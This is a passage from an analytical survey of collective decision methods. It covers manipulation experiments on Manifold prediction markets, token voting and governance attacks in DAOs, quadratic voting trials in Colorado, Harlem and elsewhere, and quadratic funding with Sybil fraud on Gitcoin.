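Much of the earlier research held that prices recover from manipulation almost at once. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this on 817 Manifold markets with at least ten traders each. These were ordinary forecasting markets, on subjects such as elections, wars and AI, and no decisions depended on their prices. The researchers randomly chose whether to push each market's price up by 5 percentage points, push it down by 5 points or leave it alone, then followed the prices for 60 days.

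| Time since the bets | Gap between raised and lowered markets | Share of the push that had disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 10 points | none |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25 percent |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31 percent |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44 percent |

Prices recovered faster in busier markets. Within a week, 33 percent of the push had disappeared in markets with an above-median number of traders and 17 percent in the others. When the researchers instead divided markets by trading in the previous 24 hours, the figures were 51 and 19 percent. In their model, more traders bring more money to bet against a wrong price, and frequent trading gives them more chances to do it. Recovery is slower if traders treat the price itself as evidence, because a push then changes what they believe. Consistent with this, 47 percent of the push disappeared within a week if Metaculus had a forecast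 for the same question and 23 percent if it didn't. Some of these differences are only weakly significant, and busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways.

Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test in 110 Manifold markets whose currency traders could exchange for dollars. They pushed prices by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72, and prices again recovered only partly over the six days for which the researchers had complete data. Play money therefore wasn't the main reason prices had failed to recover fully in the earlier test. The researchers suspect that the experiment understates the danger, since a determined manipulator would bet more than once. Their model also suggests that a push of the same size might last longer in the largest markets, because undoing it costs more, so those markets aren't necessarily the safest.

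### Thin markets in DAOs

By early 2025, DAO decision markets had averaged about 166 trades per decision, similar to the average of 136 for Manifold markets that had finished by July 2024. MetaDAO's traders have more money at stake, and the token's ordinary market price gives them an outside reference, much as Metaculus does. But no outside market prices the difference a proposal would make, and that difference decides the vote.

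If the effect of a large trade on the price fades as slowly on MetaDAO as on Manifold, a single early purchase that raised the pass price by 5 percent could exceed the usual 3 percent margin and pass a proposal with no real effect. The purchase could also be cheap relative to the money at stake. Someone who buys $500,000 of tokens at 5 percent above their value loses roughly $25,000, while some proposals have involved millions. Other holders can profit by selling to the manipulator, which would bring the price back down, but only if enough of them are paying attention that week.

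MetaDAO meets some of Hanson's conditions for avoiding selection bias. The prices determine the decision on a date everyone knows, unless the committee with emergency powers steps in. But news can arrive during the three days of trading, and if it comes at the start of the third day, two-thirds of the average price comes from trading before the news. A shorter period would reduce that problem but make manipulation easier.

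Selection bias tends to favour an uncertain option, such as coin B, over a safe one. In the vote to liquidate Ranger Finance, the safe option was to take the cash. Bets on keeping the company going counted only if traders valued the business above the cash, so selection bias should have made the fail price too high. The pass price was still about 7 percent higher than the fail price, so selection bias probably doesn't explain why Ranger's traders chose to liquidate.

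## Voting by token in blockchain organisations

Decision markets are still a novelty among DAOs. Most hold votes in which each governance token counts once, as shares do at a company meeting. They count tokens instead of people because a blockchain shows only addresses, and one person can open thousands of them. Splitting 100 tokens across ten addresses still gives only 100 votes. But tokens are for sale, so anyone with enough money can buy, or sometimes borrow, enough votes to decide what happens to everyone else's money.

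### From proposal to execution

The procedure varies, but much the same steps appear in *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a review of attacks on DAOs, and in *A Review of DAO Governance* (Han, Lee and Li, 2025).

1. A member posts a draft on a forum for comment. Putting it to a formal vote usually takes a minimum number of tokens. At Ethereum Name Service, which registers readable names for blockchain addresses, the threshold is 100,000 of the 100 million tokens.
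2. Holders who delegate their votes keep their tokens and can take the votes back. Many DAOs make holders delegate before they can vote at all, even if only to themselves.
3. The software records how many votes each address controls at a set moment. Tokens that someone buys later don't count.
4. Voting opens, usually for several days, and everyone can see the running total.
5. A proposal passes if it has a majority and meets the quorum. Bancor, a trading service, sets its quorum at 20 percent for changes to fees and 35 percent for changes to its governance. MakerDAO, which issues a digital dollar, has no quorum.
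6. Many DAOs then wait, for two days at the lending service Compound, so that members can check what the proposal's code will do.
7. The software carries out the instructions.

Many DAOs also give a small committee, often called a guardian or security council, the power to pause the software or cancel a proposal during the delay. Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026), in *Systematizing DAO Governance*, point out that a delay does little good unless somebody can act on problems found during it. They give the example of Aave, another lending service, which used its emergency powers to pause some markets in November 2023 after learning of a security flaw. Token holders then decided how to reopen them. Compound could not respond as quickly in September 2021, when an upgrade its members had approved began handing out tokens by mistake. Nobody could undo the payments, and the repair had to go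 through the same slow vote as the upgrade.

Many DAO votes are not binding. According to a figure cited by Han and colleagues, 96 percent of DAOs use Snapshot, a free platform that records votes outside the blockchain. Some use it for a preliminary poll before a binding vote, but others rely on trusted people to carry out the result. DAOs also don't vote on every important decision. Uniswap, a large trading service, has its own DAO, but a company called Uniswap Labs developed its major upgrades, and the DAO neither proposed nor voted on them.

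### Who holds the votes

Madhwal and colleagues collected data in October 2026 on 54 DAOs that vote on a blockchain, 52 of which had usable figures for delegates. In the median DAO, the largest delegate controlled 42 percent of the delegated votes, the top five controlled 89 percent and the top ten controlled 98 percent. For 38 DAOs, the researchers could work out how many delegates it takes to reach the quorum. In 24 of these, or 63 percent, the largest delegate could reach it alone. In 11 others, the quorum was higher than the total of delegated votes, so no proposal could pass until more holders delegated.

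A delegate who can meet a quorum alone can still lose the vote. Suppose holders have delegated 10 million tokens and the quorum is 3 million. A delegate with 4.2 million votes can meet the quorum, but the other delegates can defeat a proposal if they cast about three-quarters of their 5.8 million votes against it. Turnout is often too low for that. In the median DAO, turnout on recent proposals was 4.3 percent of all tokens. Feichtinger and colleagues had earlier found an average of 5 percent in a different sample, where only about a third of delegated votes were cast.

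The figures also don't show that large delegates work together or abuse their position. A delegate with 42 percent may represent thousands of small holders, which is the purpose of delegation. Two delegates may be one person with two addresses. The sample leaves out DAOs that vote only on Snapshot.

Born, Gati and colleagues tried to identify who owned the addresses that held tokens in Aave, MakerDAO, Uniswap and a smaller project called Ampleforth. Their working paper for the European Central Bank, *Who to regulate?*, covers late 2022 and May 2023. In each project, the 100 largest addresses held more than 80 percent of the tokens. Some of these addresses belonged to exchanges, which may hold tokens for many customers, so ownership is probably less concentrated than holdings by address.

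The most active voters were mostly delegates. Born and colleagues searched forums, social media and code repositories for them but could not identify 37 percent of the top voters in the first period and 46 percent in the second. They did identify the top voter at Uniswap, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, to which 125 other holders had delegated their votes by May 2023. Regulators usually need a person or company to hold responsible, and Born and colleagues conclude that public data is often not enough to identify one.

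### How protective rules concentrate power

DAOs had good reasons to adopt some of the rules that concentrate votes. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined registration, staking and delegation in 48 DAOs with large treasuries.

Registration lets a DAO exclude tokens that belong to its own treasury or that its staff haven't yet earned. Of the 48 DAOs, 36 require it, and on average holders had registered only 21 percent of the eligible tokens. One reason is that people keep tokens where they can't vote with them. Exchanges held an average of more than 10 percent of eligible tokens, and automated trading and lending services held another 3.5 percent. An exchange could vote on its customers' behalf, but few members want that. When Binance, the largest exchange, registered to vote at Uniswap in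 2022, the protests were so strong that it withdrew and called the registration a mistake.

Staking means locking up tokens for a period in return for votes. It makes a hostile takeover expensive, because the buyer can't sell the tokens before their price reacts to the damage. Pahari and colleagues know of no DAO with staking that has been attacked by someone buying tokens. This is encouraging, but only 15 of the DAOs they studied require staking to vote, and such attacks are uncommon even without it.

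The lock-up rule was meant to tie votes to a long-term stake, but holders dislike locking up their money, which can last as long as four years in some DAOs. Intermediaries offer to do it for them in exchange for the votes. The holder gets a share of the DAO's profits and a substitute token that can be sold at any time. One intermediary, Convex, has 53 percent of the votes at Curve, a trading service, and 46 percent at another project, Frax. Two others hold 57 percent at Angle and 65 percent at Balancer.

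The evidence against delegation is weaker. Delegation raised the ten largest voters' share of the votes by at least 5 percentage points in a fifth of the DAOs, and by 19.5 points at Gitcoin, which funds open-source software. But it made almost no difference in about 40 percent of the DAOs that allow it. Ownership had already concentrated the votes, since the ten largest holders had more than half the voting power in 39 of the 48 DAOs.

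Where delegation does add to the concentration of voting power, website design may be partly responsible. Tally, a popular site for choosing delegates, lists those with the most voting power first by default, which makes them the easiest to find. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (Messias and Ide, 2025) compared what token holders wrote on forums with how their delegates behaved and found frequent mismatches. However, the study could reliably link forum accounts to only 445 of the 86,445 addresses listed on Tally, and it used language models to infer what holders cared about. The findings may not apply to holders who never post.

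### Large holders and the authors of proposals

Concentrated token ownership matters more when large holders' interests conflict with the DAO's. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, a paper in *Management Science*, models this conflict. Suppose a proposal would earn one holder $2 million but cost the DAO as a whole $10 million. A holder with 1 percent of the tokens would gain from it but has little chance of getting it passed. A holder with 40 percent could probably pass it but would bear $4 million of the loss. The danger comes from holders in between. One with 15 percent would bear only $1.5 million of the loss and might have enough votes to win if turnout is low.

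The paper tests its model on weekly data from 570 DAOs between 2020 and 2024. When voting power was one standard deviation more concentrated, deposits in the DAO's services grew 3.9 percentage points more slowly the following week. Growth was lowest at intermediate levels of concentration, as the model predicts.

An effect of 3.9 points is implausibly large if it is permanent, because a DAO that lost that much every week would have about an eighth of its deposits left after a year. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because people who lose interest in a project may stop voting and withdraw their money at about the same time. The researchers got similar results when they used only the concentration they could predict from airdrops, in which a project gives tokens away, and this partly answers the objection. Madhwal and colleagues found no clear link between concentration and the total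 market value of a DAO's tokens. But their main test covered only 28 DAOs and measured size, not growth, so both results could be right.

DAOs with staking grew 5.6 to 7.2 points a week faster than those without, according to the same *Management Science* paper. This fits the idea that people vote more responsibly when they can't sell their tokens immediately. But staking often also pays a higher return, which may attract money whether or not decisions improve.

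Proposers have another kind of power. On Snapshot, the proposer chooses the options and their order, and can also vote. By default, everyone can see the proposer's vote while the ballot is open. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier, 2026) analysed 127,281 proposals and about 51 million votes from 2020 to 2023. An option the proposer had voted for received a vote share 58.8 percentage points higher than a similar option the proposer hadn't chosen. The advantage of being listed first was only 7.7 points.

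Some of that advantage comes from the author's own tokens. In ballots where both the author and other people voted, the advantage was 45.6 points, and it fell to 29.7 when the researchers removed the author's votes. In the largest financial DAOs, the full advantage was 27 to 33 points.

None of these numbers shows that proposal authors change anybody's mind. People tend to propose things they expect to pass, often after testing them on a forum, and company managers win most shareholder votes for similar reasons. Hiding the author's vote until voting closes, in some randomly chosen ballots, would help separate the author's influence from good judgement about what will pass.

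### Four disputed decisions

Feichtinger and colleagues collected 28 attacks and other incidents. Half involved someone using a large token holding, and nine involved flaws in code. Professional security reviewers look almost entirely at code, so they can miss dangers that come from the voting rules.

The best-known failure caused by code was that of The DAO, an investment fund whose name later became the general term for such organisations. It sold tokens to the public in 2016. On 17 June, before the fund was operating, an attacker exploited a flaw in its code to withdraw about $50 million in ether, Ethereum's currency. The fund's software prevented the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks. In that time, most of the Ethereum community agreed to alter the blockchain and return the investors' money. A minority refused and still run the unaltered version, Ethereum Classic. The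 investors recovered their money because the people who ran the Ethereum network could override The DAO, a power that its rules did not mention.

Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency meant to be worth a dollar, lost about $182 million through a vote on 17 April 2022. The attacker borrowed about $1 billion through a flash loan, which needs no collateral because the borrower repays it within the same blockchain transaction. The loan secured the two-thirds majority needed to carry out a proposal immediately under an emergency procedure. The attacker made about $76 million. Counting only tokens held before voting opens protects against a loan this short, but Beanstalk did not do this, and its emergency procedure removed the delay in which someone might have noticed the attack.

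People at Compound still disagree about whether it was attacked in July 2024. That month, a group led by a pseudonymous trader, Humpy, won a vote to move 499,000 of the DAO's tokens, worth about $24 million, into an investment product that the group had set up. The proposal passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636, so the winning votes represented less than 7 percent of Compound's 10 million tokens. Opponents called it a raid on the treasury, while supporters said the tokens had been sitting idle. A two-day delay before the proposal took effect gave the sides time to negotiate, and Humpy cancelled it in return for a plan to pay token holders a share of Compound's reserves.

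Abracadabra, a lending project that once held more than $6 billion, voted in October 2026 to close. Harrison (2026) reports in *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* that a first attempt in September drew just over 100 million votes, against a quorum of 3 billion. The second proposal differed only in declaring a new quorum of 300 million tokens, worth $26,000. According to the proposal, the old quorum was meaningless because only about 1 billion tokens existed, and nobody could reach the former team members who held the keys to change it on the voting platform Snapshot.

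The proposal would give people holding Abracadabra's digital dollar about four cents for each one. Two addresses voted on it. The proposal's author cast 100 million votes, almost all with tokens bought largely with money from a wallet labelled as the project's treasury. The other 296 million votes came from that wallet. Snapshot still shows the proposal as rejected.

The old quorum needed changing, since it was three times the number of existing tokens and could never be met. But a quorum is no safeguard if a proposal can set its own, and this proposal would have missed even the new figure without the treasury's votes. Companies can't vote with shares they hold in themselves. Pahari and colleagues argue that DAOs should treat treasury tokens the same way, and found that one of the 48 DAOs they studied had let such tokens register.

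### The case for DAOs

Despite these failures, DAOs manage large sums. Born and colleagues put their treasuries at $21.5 billion in May 2023, and Feichtinger and colleagues put them above $30 billion a year later. Such totals usually include the DAOs' own tokens, which would be worth much less if a DAO tried to sell them all, so the money available to spend is smaller.

Organisations that vote by token can also act quickly. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it held $3.3 billion of the reserves behind USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. USDC then fell to 87 cents. MakerDAO held about $3.1 billion of USDC to back its own currency, and its members proposed, approved and carried out limits on further exposure within 48 hours.

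Public records help members spot trouble. In early 2022 someone borrowed a large number of MakerDAO's tokens, apparently to swing a vote, and returned them without voting after other members noticed. But records only help if people read them. For almost four months in 2021, a bug on Tally turned votes against proposals into votes in favour. Every wrong vote was on the public blockchain, but in a form few users could understand. There is no evidence that the bug changed a result.

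Voters have also stopped a hostile proposal themselves. In November 2023 a buyer of tokens in Indexed Finance, a largely abandoned investment project, proposed to take control of its remaining assets. One of the founders alerted the members, who narrowly voted the proposal down. Days later a second buyer bought enough tokens to outvote the members. That buyer gave up in return for about $10,000, partly because the members were already advancing their own proposal to lock the assets away permanently. The DAO then handed control to a group of former contributors, who must approve transactions jointly.

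Feichtinger and colleagues suggest giving such a group a veto from the start. This is a sensible precaution, but voters or negotiators, not a veto committee, cancelled the proposal in each of these disputes. The delay gave them time to do so.

### The argument over reviving them

Investors argued in June 2026 about whether DAOs deserve another try. In *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*, Weiss (2026) quotes Ali Yahya of Andreessen Horowitz, who thinks the past ten years have shown that "direct democracy is a bad idea" but expects new founders to reinvent DAOs. Jake Brukhman, founder of the investment firm CoinFund, replied that governance had turned out to happen almost everywhere except on the blockchain. Simon Hudson, whose DAO manages an AI system that has sold millions of dollars' worth of art, said that DAOs were not dead, though many people had had bad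 experiences with them.

Brukhman's point fits Uniswap, where a company develops the major upgrades. Yahya's diagnosis that direct democracy is the problem fits the voting data badly, because members are not governing directly when about 4 percent of tokens are used to vote and ten delegates hold 98 percent of the delegated votes. Most DAOs look more like companies with a few dominant shareholders, but without the duties that company law places on the people in control. A founder who accepted Yahya's diagnosis might give still more power to delegates and committees, and would then need some way to hold them to account.

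## Quadratic voting in legislatures and cities

Under quadratic voting, v votes on a question cost v squared, so spending ten times as much buys only about three times as many votes, compared with ten times as many in most DAOs. Economists proposed similar pricing for public goods in the 1970s, and Glen Weyl adapted it to yes-or-no votes in the 2010s. Since 2019, several public bodies have tried quadratic voting, mostly in non-binding polls.

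### Why the price is a square

If people pay in dollars, one vote costs $1, two cost $4 and three cost $9. Suppose the issue is worth u dollars to a voter, and each vote has a probability p of changing the outcome. Buying v votes is then worth puv, so the voter chooses v to maximise

puv − v²

If one more vote has probability p of changing the outcome, and the voter values winning at u, that vote has an expected benefit of pu. A voter who already has v votes pays about 2v for the next one. The voter stops buying when the benefit equals the price, at v = pu/2, so a voter who cares three times as much buys three times as many votes.

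For example, a proposal might be worth $300 to each of 1,000 residents and cost each of 2,000 others $100. A majority vote rejects it, although the gains exceed the losses by $100,000. If p, the chance that one more vote changes the outcome, is 2 percent, each supporter buys three votes and each opponent buys one, and the proposal passes by 3,000 votes to 2,000. In a real town p would be far smaller and people would buy fractions of a vote, but each supporter would still buy three times as much as each opponent.

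Under other pricing rules, the number of votes people buy isn't proportional to how much they care. At a flat price per vote, people buy either none or as many as they can afford. If v votes cost v cubed, someone who cares four times as much buys only twice as many.

The derivation assumes that p is the same for everyone, but *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) shows that this is not quite true. When a proposal's benefits outweigh its costs, a single fierce opponent may find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to defeat it alone. Such opponents become rare as the group grows, and Lalley and Weyl prove that the expected loss from wrong decisions shrinks towards zero. Their proof covers a large group of people who vote independently and pay in money.

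### Credits instead of dollars

Hardly any government would sell votes for cash, so public trials give everyone the same number of credits to divide among several questions. The table shows some ways to spend 100 credits.

| Bills supported | Votes on each bill | Total votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 |
| 25 | 2 | 50 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 |

Giving every voter the same number of credits keeps wealth out of the vote, but the ballots then show only which issues matter most to each voter, not which voters care more. Unlike saved money, leftover credits are worthless, so everyone has a reason to use them all. With 100 credits, a voter who would pay $4,000 for one bill and $3,000 for another should cast 8 votes on the first and 6 on the second, and so should a voter who would pay $4 and $3.

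The credit system also rewards tactical voting. Supporters of a bill that is sure to rank first do better to spend their credits on a closer contest, but if enough of them do this, the bill may no longer rank first.

The efficiency theorem does not cover quadratic voting with a fixed budget of credits. In *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024) argue that the results for money should carry over to large groups, because the amount each person wants to spend falls as the group grows, until any budget covers it. This argument seems incomplete, because people with enough credits for their ideal number of votes may not stop there when the remaining credits have no other use. Georgescu and colleagues also prove that, with either money or credits, a voter can sometimes gain by backing another option more strongly than their real favourite.

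### Colorado's bill-ranking polls

Colorado's legislators propose far more spending each spring than the state can afford. In 2018 the Democrats in the state's House of Representatives could each vote for the 15 bills they thought most deserving. According to RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature*, Representative Chris Hansen called the result a "big blob" of bills with about the same support. Weyl started the RadicalxChange foundation to promote quadratic voting and related ideas.

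In 2019 the caucus tried quadratic voting, with help from RadicalxChange. The ballot covered 107 bills, according to *Organize, Then Vote* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). This time the leaders got a clear order of priority and could see how steeply support fell from one bill to the next.

Colorado state agencies began using quadratic voting in June 2020. *Quadratic Voting in Colorado* (Erichsen and Prewitt, 2021) describes how officials practised by voting on their favourite sports teams, then debated and ranked their goals for the year. The Department of Higher Education used the method to set budget priorities. A task force on mental health and addiction services used it to vote on 19 proposals and found strong support for creating a new state agency, which the governor endorsed. The governor's office did not adopt some other results, which disappointed some participants.

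Senate Democrats joined in 2021, when the two caucuses ranked more than 80 bills competing for $50 million. Senate Republicans held their own poll in 2022, according to RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in Colorado*. By March 2023 the Democrats were ranking 140 bills.

None of these polls was binding, and leaders sometimes advanced low-ranked bills that they considered critical. In 2023 the legislature created an "In God We Trust" licence plate although Democrats had ranked the bill at the bottom. But Hansen, by then a senator, said in KUNC's *Secret survey results reveal top bills at state Capitol* (2023) that higher-ranked bills generally came up for a vote earlier and so had a better chance. The Senate president, Steve Fenberg, called the poll "just a data point", but former senator Kerry Donovan blamed it for the death of her 2022 bill on investigating wildfires. Another bill, to buy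 cameras that detect wildfires, ranked low in the House poll and died year after year without a public vote there.

Outsiders could not check who had ranked these bills low, because the polls were anonymous and RadicalxChange deleted the individual ballots after tallying them. In spring 2023 legislators rejected an amendment that would have guaranteed public access to the results, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers block effort to require public access to secret survey results* (2023). The conservative Public Trust Institute and a resident sued that July.

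Judge David Goldberg ruled for the plaintiffs on 5 January 2024. The legislature's lawyers had argued that members who fill in a form separately are not holding a meeting, and that the poll decided nothing because every bill still needed public hearings and votes. Goldberg held in the Denver District Court's *Order re* (2024) that collecting legislators' views one at a time and sending back the total was a "serial meeting", and that choosing priorities was part of making policy. He therefore found that the anonymous poll was an illegal secret ballot. He called quadratic voting useful and lawful, and banned it only "without full transparency".

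The Democrats could have kept quadratic voting and published members' names, but they appear to have dropped the method. KUNC's *Colorado Democrats eliminate secrecy from bill ranking survey and reveal spending priorities* (2024) describes a Google form on which members picked a limited number of top bills in three categories. It does not mention credits, or each extra vote requiring more of them. More than 200 proposals were competing for about $25 million. Among senators, five bills tied for first place in the category for bills costing over $200,000. It is unclear whether an anonymous poll would still be illegal. Rocky Mountain Voice's *Who gets to know?* reports campaigners' warnings that a 2024 law lets legislators bypass open-meetings rules.

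The five-way tie looks like the blob of 2018 and is some evidence that quadratic voting separates bills better than a fixed number of equal votes. Asking members to rank the bills or divide points among them might separate them just as well. A clear ranking also isn't necessarily a good one, and no study has compared the bills that passed with those another method would have chosen. Most of the evidence of benefits comes from RadicalxChange, which supplied the software and invites officials to contact it about consulting. It also reports the overrides and the court's ruling.

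Publishing the names might also change the votes. Legislators may spend credits to please constituents or donors instead of helping the bills they prefer, which they have little reason to do when the ballot is secret. Goldberg considered the exposure a benefit because voters are entitled to know their representatives' priorities.

### Harlem, Taiwan and Gramado

In spring 2023 a New York City council member, Kristin Richardson Jordan, invited residents of her Harlem district to rank 12 spending proposals online. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in New York City* reports that the organisers guarded against false identities by comparing each registration with the voter roll and mailing voting codes only to people they found on it. They could not find 20 percent of the names. An affordable housing scheme came first with 136 votes, and a playground came second with 119.

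The poll was advisory. The foundation's account doesn't give turnout, which can't be worked out from the vote totals because 136 votes might come from 136 people casting one each or 34 people casting four each. About 80 percent of participants said they were satisfied with the process. Around 18 percent left credits unspent despite written instructions, a video and an on-screen warning, which RadicalxChange takes as a sign that some people didn't understand the method. The poll also took no account of cost, although the housing scheme needed $1 million and a set of small park improvements near the bottom of the list needed $50,000.

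Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon, a government competition for ideas to improve public services, put 136 proposals to a quadratic vote in 2019. Cheng and colleagues cite this vote as an example of a very long ballot but do not say how many people voted or whether the result was binding.

In Brazil, the city council of Gramado used quadratic voting to plan which matters to vote on. ITS Rio's *Brazil Can Point the Way to Democracy* quotes the council's speaker as saying that members "found it strange at first". The council has nine members, according to Câmara Municipal de Gramado's *Resolução Nº 14, de 18 de dezembro de 2017* (2017), so at most nine people voted if only councillors took part. The vote enacted nothing, and neither account establishes that the council had to follow the ranking when setting its agenda. A theorem about large groups also gives little reason to expect quadratic voting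 to work well among nine people who know one another and can trade favours. The Rockefeller Foundation mentions another Brazilian test, at the city hall of João Pessoa.

### Tests of whether it decides better

Casella and Sanchez (2019), in *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting. An Experiment on Four California Propositions*, compared quadratic voting with an ordinary majority vote. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians online and asked about four proposals: bilingual teaching, immigration checks by police, teachers' tenure and public votes on large building projects. Each person divided 100 points among the proposals to show how much each one mattered. Half then voted by a simplified quadratic method, in which they could cast four votes worth 1 each, three worth 1.2 each, two worth 1.5 each or one worth 2. The other half used storable votes, a simpler method that gives each person one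 ordinary vote on every proposal and one bonus vote to add to any of them.

Neither method changed any result in the actual samples, so Casella and Sanchez drew people at random from each sample to create 10,000 simulated elections per method. The two samples happened to differ on immigration, so the researchers also ran an adjusted version that made them more comparable, with the results below. A score of 0 means the method does no better than coin tosses, and 100 means the side with more importance points always wins.

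| Adjusted simulations | Quadratic voting | One bonus vote |
|---|---|---|
| Score under majority voting | 91 | 84 |
| Score under the new method | 98 | 91 |
| Elections in which a minority won at least once | 38 percent | 29 percent |
| Share of those elections in which total welfare fell | 17 percent | 22 percent |

Both methods gained seven points over majority voting, so the simulations give little reason to prefer the more complicated one. In the unadjusted version, quadratic voting gained three points, from 95 to 98, a difference that was not statistically significant. Welfare fell in about 30% of the cases in that version where a minority won.

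The test also can't detect the main weakness of equal credits, which is that they ignore differences in how much voters care overall. Casella and Sanchez gave everyone 100 importance points, so their measure of success also assumes that all voters care equally about the four proposals taken together.

Researchers have also studied whether quadratic surveys measure opinion better than the usual scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". People can call everything very important on the usual scale, but a quadratic survey gives them a limited budget, so they have to choose. In *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, Bassetti, Chen and Dias cite earlier work in which quadratic surveys better identified the issues people cared about most. Cheng and colleagues cite their own 2021 finding that answers to quadratic surveys matched people's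 behaviour more closely.

Bassetti and colleagues then tested whether the better measurement changes decisions. In Brisbane, Australia, they surveyed residents using either the quadratic or the ordinary method and randomly chose which kind of result each city councillor received. They could observe 26 councillors voting on ten items each. For every 10-point rise in residents' support, councillors' support rose by 7.4 points with the quadratic results and 7.1 points with the ordinary ones, with no detectable difference between the two. A trial this small could easily miss a modest effect, and councillors who follow their party may ignore any survey. Still, Chen co-wrote both this study and some of the favourable earlier ones, and a null result from a supporter of the method deserves some weight.

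Quadratic ballots are hard to fill in because adding a vote to one option means working out which others to cut. Cheng and colleagues had 41 people fill in quadratic surveys with either 6 or 24 options. Some used an ordinary screen, and others first sorted the options into those they leaned towards, leaned against or felt neutral about. People who sorted first spent more time on each option and jumped around the list less. In interviews, they said they thought more about what they wanted and less about operating the controls. This suggests that better design can help, but the study didn't establish that the final votes were more accurate, and its longer survey was less than a quarter as long as Colorado's 2019 ballot.

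Simplifying the ballot doesn't remove the difficulty either. In the California experiment, 40 percent of people put everything on one proposal, and about half chose a type of vote that, according to the researchers' model, didn't fit their stated priorities.

### A binding budget vote in Aarau

In 2023, the Swiss town of Aarau let residents decide how to spend about 55,000 francs, using a points ballot but not quadratic voting. *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1,703 people voted, in a town of about 22,000. Each voter divided 10 points among at least three of 33 projects, and the town chose the winners by the method of equal shares.

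1. Each voter receives an equal share of the budget, in this case about 32 francs.
2. A project can win only if the people who gave it points can cover its cost from their shares.
3. The count starts with the project that gives its supporters the most points for their money, and deducts the cost from their shares.
4. It repeats this with the money that remains until no group of supporters can afford another project.

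A "wild bees' paradise" was the third most popular project, with points from 33.6 percent of voters. It would have cost 40 percent of the budget, but its supporters held only 33.6 percent of the money, so they couldn't pay for it. The usual method, which funds the most popular projects until the money runs out, would have funded it.

Equal shares funded 17 projects, and the usual method would have funded 7 from the same ballots. Five districts got more projects than they would have under the usual method, and none got fewer. This comparison is cleaner than any in Colorado because only the counting rule differs. It doesn't show that the 17 projects were worth more in total, since a rule that favours cheap projects will fund a larger number of projects.

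In surveys, the share of voters who preferred equal shares to the usual method rose from 54 percent before the vote to 80 percent afterwards. But only 53 percent said they understood how equal shares picks the winners, and 41 percent thought it fair that popular projects can lose this way. Pournaras and colleagues designed the process with the town, so they were partly evaluating their own work.

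The result was binding in that the town selected the winners for funding without a further political choice. By the end of 2024, nine of the 17 projects were finished, five had an extension and three had fallen through, mainly because of feasibility and funding problems. Two Polish towns, Świecie and Wieliczka, also used equal shares for their budgets in 2023. Świecie funded 17 of 22 projects where the usual count would have funded 9, and Wieliczka funded 30 of 64 where it would have funded 23.

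## Quadratic funding, fake identities and collusion

Quadratic funding divides a sponsor's money according to what people donate themselves, whereas Aarau's residents divided a public budget by voting. Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl published the formula in 2019. Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software, has since used it to hand out tens of millions of dollars, so the formula's problems are unusually well documented.

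### How the match works

If n people donate c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, the project receives

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, and the sponsor pays the part that the donations don't cover. If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100, so the project receives $10,000 and the sponsor pays $9,900 of it. If one person gives $100, the project receives $100 and the sponsor pays nothing.

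The formula is a response to free-riding. Someone who donates to free software gets only a small part of the benefit, so people give too little. With 100 donors of $1 and a full match, one more cent from any donor brings the project about one more dollar. Donors therefore keep giving until another dollar of funding is worth only a cent to each of them. At that point the last dollar is worth $1 to the 100 donors combined, which is the efficient level of funding. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) gives the general result that selfish donors who keep adjusting to one another's donations settle at the amount that maximises total benefit less cost.

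This result assumes that the sponsor pays the full amount given by the formula. Each Gitcoin round has a fixed matching pool, usually $50,000 to $200,000, so Gitcoin scales every match by the same factor to fit it. The table shows the matches from a $7,400 pool before and after one person enters project C and poses as 100 donors.

| Project | Donations | Match by the formula | Scaled match without C | Scaled match with C |
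|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 of $1 | $9,900 | $4,950 | $2,966 |
| B | 50 of $2 | $4,900 | $2,450 | $1,468 |
| C | 100 of $1, all from one person | $9,900 | | $2,966 |

With an unlimited pool, the owner of C would make $9,900 and get the $100 back. Scaling reduces the gain to $2,966, but the money comes from A and B instead of from the sponsor.

Scaling also weakens the theorem when everyone is honest. If the pool covers half of what the formula requires, another cent brings project A about 50 cents instead of a dollar. Donors then stop giving while another dollar of funding is still worth about $2 to them as a group.

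### Gitcoin's rounds

Gitcoin's first round, in early 2019, distributed a few thousand dollars. By late 2025, Gitcoin had distributed a total of more than $67 million to more than 5,000 projects, according to its *GG24 is LIVE*.

Fraud grew as the funding grew. *Gitcoin Grants Rounds*, a history that an AI model compiled from Gitcoin's forum, reports that analysts judged 16,000 of the 44,000 contributors in the June 2022 round to be fake identities used in Sybil attacks. These accounts had made 168,000 of the 623,000 contributions, and the history puts the fraud prevented at $879,000. Nobody knows how many fakes the analysts missed or how many real donors they excluded. Much of the analysis relied on unpublished code, so outsiders could not check it.

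Gitcoin added several defences. After one project received about 65 percent of the money in its category in late 2021, Gitcoin capped each project at 2.5 percent of the matching pool in the next round. Gitcoin Passport scores donors on evidence that they are distinct people, such as established online accounts. In 2023 Gitcoin also began giving less weight to donors who resemble one another.

Fake donors are cheap to create because the typical donation is so small. In the main rounds of Gitcoin's 19th series, in late 2023, 57,363 donors made 268,000 contributions worth $494,000, according to Gitcoin. The average contribution was $1.84, and in the round for Ethereum infrastructure it was about 70 cents.

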